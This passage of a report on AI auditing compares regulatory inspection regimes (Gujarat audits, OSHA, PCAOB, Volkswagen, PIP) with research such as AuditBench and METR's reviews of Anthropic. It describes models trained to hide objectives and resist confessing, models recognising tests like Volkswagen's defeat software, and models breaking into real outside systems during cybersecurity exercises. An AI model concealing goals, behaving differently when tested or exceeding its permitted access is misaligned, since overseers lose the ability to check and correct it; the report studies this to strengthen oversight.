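Levine (2012) told Congress why the researchers had not used companies' own injury logs. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the company to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even while real injuries fall. The study instead used workers' compensation claims, which inspections don't affect in this way. Judging AI testing by the number of incidents companies report would create the same problem, because a company that began keeping complete records would seem to have become more dangerous.

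The Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as only "moderate", although Levine called the design a gold standard. Cal/OSHA had run a lottery, but the researchers couldn't see which other firms were in the draw, so they had to find comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. Inspectors could also skip some of the firms drawn, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group.

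The federal agency, OSHA, ran a similar lottery. This time the researchers had the full list of 13,251 workplaces and committed to their main analysis in advance. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces drawn in the lottery, or by 4% at those the agency inspected. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

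The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger fall in injuries of 9% over five years. Part of the gap may come from inspections in the comparison group. OSHA inspected about 80% of the workplaces it drew, but also 24% of the others within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. Dividing the 3% difference in injuries by the 56-point difference in inspection rates gives a crude corrected estimate of about 5%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the longer period and a different analysis, so the true effect might be anywhere from 4% to 9%.

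*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces on either side of a cutoff above which inspection became much more likely, without using the lottery data. It estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Studies using three different methods have therefore found that inspections make workplaces somewhat safer.

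Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces where they would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. These gains are predictions, and OSHA would have to try the method to confirm them. The choice of site matters a lot because OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024).

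These inspectors prevented fewer than one injury in ten, even though they could enter the site, knew what hazards to look for and could fine the owner. AI testers usually have less access and less power, so it would be surprising if their visits prevented a much larger share of harm.

### Who audits the auditors?

American public companies choose and pay the accounting firms that audit them, much as Gujarat's factories did. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those firms. Its inspectors re-examine a sample of each firm's audits every year or every three years, depending on how many public companies the firm audits, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*. Companies still pay their auditors, so the PCAOB offers evidence on what re-checks can do without the other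 Gujarat reforms.

That evidence is weaker because the accounting firms weren't chosen at random. Counting the faults inspectors find wouldn't settle the matter either. The PCAOB inspects many audits because they look risky, so the share of inspected audits with faults isn't typical of all audits.

The best design uses the timing of the first inspections. In a study that Chicago Booth's *2015-16 IGM Year in Review* describes, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used the fact that the new regime reached companies on different dates. The date depended on when a company's financial year ended, which firm audited it, and when the inspectors got to that firm, none of which had much to do with how honest the company was. If investors' behavior changes at one company in March and at another in October, each time just after the regime arrives, another cause is unlikely. The study found that investors reacted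 more strongly to earnings news after the regime began. This is good evidence that oversight made investors trust the accounts more, but less direct evidence that the accounts were more accurate.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) studied foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It compared firms open to PCAOB inspection with firms whose governments refused to allow it. The firms open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, which supports a causal reading, but countries that refused inspections may have changed in other ways over the same years. The paper describes the result as an association.

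Share prices provide a third kind of evidence. In *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, Chen and Conaway found that investors reacted badly when a country where an American company did much of its business denied the PCAOB access, and well when such a country later granted it. Investors also reacted badly when an inspected auditor failed to fix problems with its quality controls. These reactions show what investors believe about inspections, but those beliefs can be wrong.

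These studies make it likely that inspecting auditors improves their work even if the client still pays them, but they don't show by how much. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would have a harder job than the PCAOB because AI testing has few agreed steps. Financial auditors follow detailed standards, so an inspector can point to a required step that an auditor skipped. An inspector who thought an AI test was too shallow would often have only a professional opinion to weigh against the tester's.

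### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Official emissions tests traditionally took place in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. A computer can detect differences between this and ordinary driving. For example, the wheels turn but nobody moves the steering wheel.

Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from the steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

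Researchers exposed this without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, had paid West Virginia University to study how diesel cars sold in America performed in normal driving. In 2013 the university's engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on roads in California and beyond. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

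The engineers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen didn't admit the cheating until September 2015. In between, it blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and the company confessed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

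More frequent laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every time. Independent laboratories would not have helped either, since the cars also passed in the regulator's own. Exposing the fraud took a measurement that the software didn't recognize and a regulator that could block the next year's sales. Europe had such measurements but no regulator with that power. The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory, but EU law judged a car only by its laboratory result.

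The EU has since added a road test using portable equipment, which new car types have had to pass since September 2017 and all new cars since September 2019. The route and traffic vary, so software can't recognize the test simply by matching a known pattern. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit and later 1.43 times, so a diesel car allowed 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer in the laboratory could emit 168 on the road, and later 114.

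Manufacturers and national authorities must also test cars that customers have been driving, and independent laboratories may do so. Under a law that took effect in September 2020, each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered there the year before. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

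An AI company could copy Volkswagen's trick by recognizing testers' accounts and sending their requests to a more cautious model. Some models can also recognize a test without being programmed to. In either case, testers would need to measure the same system in a way that doesn't look like a test and compare the result with the official one. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody could yet explain it.

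### How PIP's implants passed

In 2001, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. European law left checking such products to private certifiers that manufacturers chose and paid. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It announced every visit in advance and never looked at PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. The visits covered PIP's quality system (its written procedures for making and checking implants), which was in order. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the certifier.

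The German patient who brought the case argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel. A chemical test of one implant could also have revealed the fraud. Instead, French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

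The court decided that certifiers had to make surprise visits, test products or read business records only if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. This is a poor way to catch fraud, because a certifier that never looks at the product is unlikely to find such evidence.

The European Commission recommended unannounced visits in 2013, and the Medical Device Regulation made them compulsory when it took effect in May 2021. Certifiers had to visit each manufacturer at least once a year and make a surprise visit at least once every five years, when they had to test samples from the production line or the market. As a rule, a lead auditor could not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, and a manufacturer could not apply to two certifiers at once for the same approval. But the manufacturer still chose and paid the certifier. PIP's fraud lasted about nine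 years, so at the minimum rate the company would have faced one or perhaps two surprise visits.

A review of an AI company's safety policy has the same weakness as TÜV Rheinland's visits if the reviewer never tests the model. Black-box tests, in turn, won't reveal that a company ignores its own policy or that its staff use a more capable version of the model internally.

### What separated the regimes that worked

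| Regime | Who chose and paid the checker | What the checker examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Emissions, on an agreed date | 29% of readings were false passes |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment, central fund | The same, plus surprise re-checks of 20% | About 80% fewer false passes, lower emissions |
| Random workplace inspections | The government | The workplace, without warning | 4% to 9% fewer injuries |
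| US financial audits since 2002 | The company, with a public inspector over the auditor | Accounts, with a sample of audits re-examined | Probably better audits |
| Volkswagen | The manufacturer, with some government tests | A car on rollers, in a known pattern | Cars far over the limit passed for years |
| PIP | The manufacturer | Written procedures, on announced visits | Fraud continued for about nine years |

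Who pays the auditor seems to matter, but the table doesn't support treating it as the only factor. Financial audits probably improved while companies still paid for them, and Volkswagen's cars passed tests in a government laboratory. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, it is reasonable to expect similar reforms to work in other audit markets, but the trial's own paper includes the caveat that the results may not apply to other industries.

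For AI, the case for changing who pays is strong, but random assignment would be hard to copy. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms that could do much the same job. Brundage and colleagues describe a handful of specialized groups, some focused on deception and others on biology, so a random draw could send the wrong specialists. A public body could choose the tester instead. A central fund would be easier to set up than in Gujarat because there are few AI companies to collect from and they are rich. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for much more auditing, but they don't recommend a particular payment model because there is so little evidence. Even with a fund, testers wouldn't be fully independent while they rely on a company's goodwill for access to its next model.

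AI testers can surprise a company more easily than factory inspectors can. They can open an ordinary customer account and test the deployed system without telling anyone, although the company may notice thousands of strange requests from one account. Surprise is harder when inspecting what happens inside the company, such as how staff use an unreleased model, because an inspector would need the right to arrive unannounced and look at records. TÜV Rheinland could have done this at PIP but did not.

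Independent re-checks look like the part of the Gujarat system that would transfer best to AI testing. If a government licensed private testers, a second team could repeat one in five of their tests. For a fair comparison, the company would have to keep an unchanged copy of the tested version. Even then, two good teams can get different results from the same model. Such differences averaged out over hundreds of plants in Gujarat but wouldn't over a dozen developers, so the second team would need to see the first team's full records to tell whether a disagreement came from chance or poor testing.

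Of the features of these inspection systems, the penalties may be the hardest to apply to AI. Gujarat's Board regulated about 20,000 plants and could cut off power to one of them with little effect on anyone else. A government might hesitate to suspend a model that its own departments and millions of businesses rely on. A smaller penalty that it is willing to impose, such as delaying the company's next release, could work better than a large one that nobody expects it to use. California's regulator had a similar power to delay Volkswagen's new cars.

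Governments will also find it difficult to learn whether their AI testing works. The federal OSHA study covered 13,251 workplaces, and its estimate of a 4% effect was still uncertain. A comparison of six AI companies under one regime with six under another could not detect an effect of that size, and AI has no equivalent of workers' compensation claims to measure harm. A government could instead randomize something more plentiful than companies, such as the less dangerous flaws that its testers report. It could choose half of them at random for an early surprise retest, warn the companies that some flaws would be retested early, and count how many in each half remained six months later. That would show whether retests lead to repairs, but not whether the repairs prevent harm.

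## Scope and access: what auditors find when they can see more

TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud at PIP partly because it never examined an implant. AI auditors' findings also depend on what a company lets them see, and researchers have tried to measure how much access matters. They train a fault into a model, then ask other people or AI models to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can compare how often investigators with more or less access identify it correctly.

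### Four teams look for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known exercise of this kind, which took place at Anthropic in 2025. It involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that the language model learns to give high-scoring answers. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of learning to be helpful.

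The researchers made up 52 of these biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on invented documents describing the biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had not been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it to conceal that aim when questioned.

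Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried prompts meant to provoke revealing behavior, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognize. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

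Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The training data was also unusually informative, because it included documents about the biases the model was exploiting. A company won't have such documents if its model develops a flaw by accident.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

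Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't take part again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine.

The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They trained four models to have each behavior, two using example conversations and two using documents that described it. Within each pair, one model got stronger training against confessing the behavior than the other.

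The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which was told that each target had a planted behavior. In each run, it questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the behavior. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator did 16 runs on each target with each set of tools.

Some of the tools were prompting techniques for drawing out what a model has been trained to hide in its answers. Prefilling makes the model start its answer with words the investigator has chosen. User sampling has the model write the user's next message. Text completion has the model continue raw text without the conversation format. In the assisted versions, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for each technique.

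| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three techniques, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

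The unassisted techniques made no difference, partly because the investigator used them badly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

White-box tools helped less than Anthropic's exercise might suggest. On the easiest models, those trained on documents and only lightly trained against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points, partly because the investigator couldn't always use what it saw. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might do more with the same evidence. In an earlier exercise, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models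 that deliberately underperform.

Sheshadri and colleagues classify the three prompting techniques as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs. But many commercial services don't let customers write the start of the model's answer or remove the conversation format. An outside tester would have to ask the company for that access, so reaching the 58% success rate takes more than an ordinary account provides.

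How a model had learned its behavior mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A government that had tested its methods only on models trained on documents would expect assisted text completion to find more than 80% of hidden behaviors, and would be badly wrong about models trained in other ways.

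Different methods also revealed different behaviors. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's results, the investigator did worse overall but identified the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 runs. If a government pays for two rounds of testing, it will probably learn more by using two methods than by using the better one twice.

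The success rates affect how much assurance a clean audit gives. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault before the audit, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 9.5% if the auditors find 58% of such faults, but only to about 16% if they find 22%.

AuditBench doesn't test how realistic it is to assume no false alarms. The investigator wasn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right, and all 56 models had a planted behavior, so there was no sound model to flag by mistake. False alarms would probably be a problem, because models under honesty steering often produced false confessions, and the investigator then wasted time on them.

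### How natural faults may differ

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small, recognizable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely and leave no such trace. The investigator also knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether a fault exists.

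In other ways the planted faults may be harder to find. The researchers trained their models not to confess, while a natural fault might be easy to see, like the flattery that ChatGPT users noticed in 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also far weaker than the models an auditor could use in late 2026. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, so the 58% can't serve as an estimate of the share of natural faults that an audit would find.

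Planted faults are more useful for checking the testers. Nobody should rely on a team that can't find planted faults to find ones that arose by accident. A government could have companies submit a few altered models among the ordinary ones, without telling the testers which are which. It should also include some unaltered copies to count false alarms, which wasn't possible with AuditBench.

### What each kind of access can support

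Different kinds of access let auditors answer different questions, so the value of more access depends on what they need to find out. A tester with a model's weights can examine its internal activity in great detail without learning whether the company's staff read the monitoring alerts.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The public system gave dangerous answers to these requests | The model lacks the ability to do what it refuses to do |
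| Grey-box, such as control over the filters | The filter stopped this attack, and the model alone would not have | The model has no hidden objective |
| White-box | Internal activity linked to a known fault appeared in these conversations | Staff follow the company's safety policy |
| A helpful-only version | The model failed at this task even without its trained refusals | The public version's safeguards work |
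| Training records | The company trained the model on questions from a public test | The model will behave well in situations unlike its training |
| Logs of real use | The monitoring missed these incidents | Nothing happened outside the logs |
| Interviews with staff | The company knew of a problem before the release | The staff's own estimates are accurate |

Preparing logs for an outside evaluator has already exposed an incident that the developer's own search missed. In 2026 Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a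 fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. So METR's request for evidence uncovered a gap in the company's search before METR had read anything. Black-box testing of the public model could not have revealed that gap, because the incidents happened in evaluations that only the company had records of. The wider search still relied on Anthropic's own model to judge Anthropic's logs, so an outside auditor might want to repeat the review on a sample.

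### From the model to the whole company

Auditors also have to decide what to audit. The narrowest audits cover only the model, as do most of the government tests published so far. Wider audits cover the whole deployed system. Still wider audits cover how the company uses its models internally, or the company as a whole, including its security, its safety decisions and the people who make them.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, testers might correctly find that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but that would give them little information about the risk from a company that lets an unrestricted copy of the model write and run code on its own servers.

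*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the AI systems companies use internally differ from the ones they sell. Staff often use helpful-only versions. The company may also let a model read its private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot could do. Employees may be able to rewrite the model's instructions, and one of them could give it a harmful goal, either deliberately or through a badly worded prompt.

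Outsiders can't easily see how a company uses its AI models internally. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers run experiments and journalists write about it. Internal use produces no such signals, so a regulator may not know that a system exists, let alone ask to test it. There may also be no obvious time to test it because, as Kwon and Casper point out, an internal system doesn't need the stable versions that customers expect, so staff can keep training it and connecting it to other systems. A rule that requires tests at release wouldn't cover a model the company never releases. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of visibility with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

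These internal systems also affect later public products. If a company uses an internal model to design and train the next one, a fault in the internal model could carry over into a public product. An auditor who starts at the release would not see where the fault came from.

Some auditing of internal use has begun. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The pilot covered a single month. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

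### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible. The levels rise as auditors see more and take less on trust:

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Confidence it supports | Status |
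|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Much of what the company tells them | Limited, and mostly about that system | Today's best practice; the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company tells them | Higher, and partly about the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | High, and about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
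| AAL-4 | The same, closely enough to detect deception | Not the company's honesty | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues judge that nobody yet has the technical methods or the organizations to reach the top two levels. AAL-4 is hard because, to rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the company hadn't run an undisclosed model. That would probably mean accounting for most of the company's computing power, using some records supplied by the company itself.

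Volkswagen and PIP both deceived the people checking them, and AAL-4 is the only level that is meant to rule out similar deception. Until someone makes it work, even a good audit of an AI company depends partly on the company's honesty. That is often reasonable, since lying to an auditor is risky and many employees would have to keep quiet. But an audit report should disclose that it depends on the company's honesty, and a grade of AAL-1 or AAL-2 would be a short way to do so.

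### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk, with different access each time, so comparing its reviews gives some idea of how private evidence affects what an auditor finds.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had shared non-public material and based part of its argument on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had reported the model automating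 one of them.

The October review covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report Anthropic published in August. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They didn't think the report came close to ruling out misalignment.

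The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the clearest case so far of private access changing an outside judgment of an AI company. The reviewers needed only the fuller text, not special tools or model weights. Someone who reasoned well from the public report could still have been too confident in the monitoring.

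METR got much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees, which comes to about half a year's work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

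Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of them gave 1.1 to 2.9.

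*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote in the private version of the same report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but it would give most readers a different idea of how close the company was to a factor of two than the 1.97 figure would.

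METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The second finding matters because Anthropic uses such thresholds to decide when to take more precautions.

Auditors can't rely only on what staff tell them in interviews and internal polls. Brinsa reports that in an emoji poll on Anthropic's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher might set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days but still wait as long for the training run, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

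Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from records and interviews, so it could judge what the company's data implied about those models but couldn't check the data by running its own tests. A recurring audit would need both records and direct testing, because a black-box tester can get plenty of answers from a model but has no records to explain them.

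### What readers could check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa notes that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

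METR's estimate may well be right, but other researchers can't redo the analysis, and the known evidence allows a wide range of answers. The assessment gives a useful conclusion to readers who trust METR, but other readers get only a benchmark trend with an uncertain slope and a list of the information withheld from them.

Anthropic could have redacted any part of the October review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that they didn't change any conclusions during the company's review. Still, even an unused veto is a problem, because the public would not learn about a review that the company had blocked. If nine favorable reviews appear and a tenth is blocked, the nine look more reassuring than they should. A right to disclose that a company has blocked or redacted something, like the one METR had in November, removes much of that problem without revealing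 secrets.

### Secrets, theft and ways to share evidence

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic told METR that it aimed its redactions at confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. For people who worry about the speed of AI development, this is also a safety argument, because publishing methods for faster progress would speed up every developer. But an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction protects such methods or spares the company embarrassment.

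A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and nobody can take the copy back. Every outside computer that holds the weights is another place to steal them from. Details of how a safeguard works, or of an attack that gets past it, could help criminals even if they never obtain the model.

Most proposed solutions let auditors see sensitive information without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors could, for example, read documents or run tests on the company's own machines in a secure room and leave with only their notes. For information too sensitive even for that, an AI system could do the analysis and give the auditors a summary, but they would then have to trust the system and probably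 the company that set it up.

Auditors can also miss evidence when only some of the team has full access. If only two of ten auditors can see the training records, the other eight can't notice that the records contradict something they heard in an interview. The prompting techniques that worked best in AuditBench need large numbers of varied prompts, so they don't suit secure rooms unless the auditors can bring in their own software. A company would have to plan for this when setting up the room.

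Brundage and colleagues also recommend two versions of the audit report, with the full one going to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. That would help with the November assessment's main weakness, because somebody outside the audit team could compare the conclusions with the evidence. But a board has an interest in good news, and a regulator may lack the experts to spot a mistake.

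Another option is to have a second team of auditors read the redacted evidence and publish only whether it agrees, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges repeated some of the pollution auditors' measurements. For METR's November assessment, a few specialists could have used the same private data to make their own estimate before seeing METR's, then published the number. If they had also arrived at about two, readers would have had more reason to believe it, and Anthropic wouldn't have revealed anything more to its competitors.

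In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to the company similar to that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The access could still produce a good deal of evidence, as METR's eleven weeks did. But a recurring test would require Anthropic to grant the same access again even in a year when the auditors expect to find something bad, and nobody could force it to do so without a legal right of access.

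## Tests that check only for known failures

Even testers with full access to a model can miss failures they haven't thought to test for, and repeating the same tests makes this problem worse. Developers fix the failures that the tests expose, so after a few rounds most of the remaining failures are ones the tests can't detect. The software engineer Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox in *Software Testing Techniques*, because a farmer who keeps spraying the same pesticide ends up with insects that it doesn't kill.

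Suppose testers run the same 100 checks twice a year. In January a model fails 20 of them. The company fixes those 20 failures, and in July the model passes every check. If the model also had 200 failures in January that the checks didn't cover, it may still have all of them. But a reader who sees the score rise from 80% to 100% would probably conclude that the model had become much safer.

A perfect score can mislead in three ways. The test questions may have leaked into the model's training data. The tests may leave out a whole category of failure. Or the company may have fixed the model's failures on the tested examples without fixing similar failures.

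### Leaked questions and the end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, and it became a standard test of AI coding. Each problem was a fault in an open-source program that somebody had already repaired. The model got the unrepaired code and a description of the fault, and its repair had to pass tests it couldn't see.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some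 hidden tests rejected correct repairs over details that the problem description hadn't mentioned, such as a function's name. Others required features that weren't part of the problem. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers was unlikely to score much above 84%.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required, taken from the program's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and changed its approach along the way. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem description for some problems. For one problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the ID number to do this.

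Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the set, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well, and OpenAI didn't estimate how much leakage had raised the scores, so readers can't correct for it.

Leaked test questions are more likely to produce a false pass in tests of safeguards than in tests of dangerous abilities. A model trained on a safeguard test's requests may refuse those requests but answer similar ones, so it looks safer than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that has seen the answers scores too high, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

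Tests can also stop being useful without any leak, once models can answer nearly every question. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined tests of biological knowledge that could help with either medicine or weapons. They used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many of the tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risks. A government using only the easy tasks could have seen almost no change in scores while the abilities it was worried about grew.

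### A failure nobody had tested for

Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026 during exercises built by the testing firm Irregular, and so did models from Google and Meta. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden flag from fictional companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was unintentionally left open, and that one of the fictional companies turned out to share its name with a real domain.

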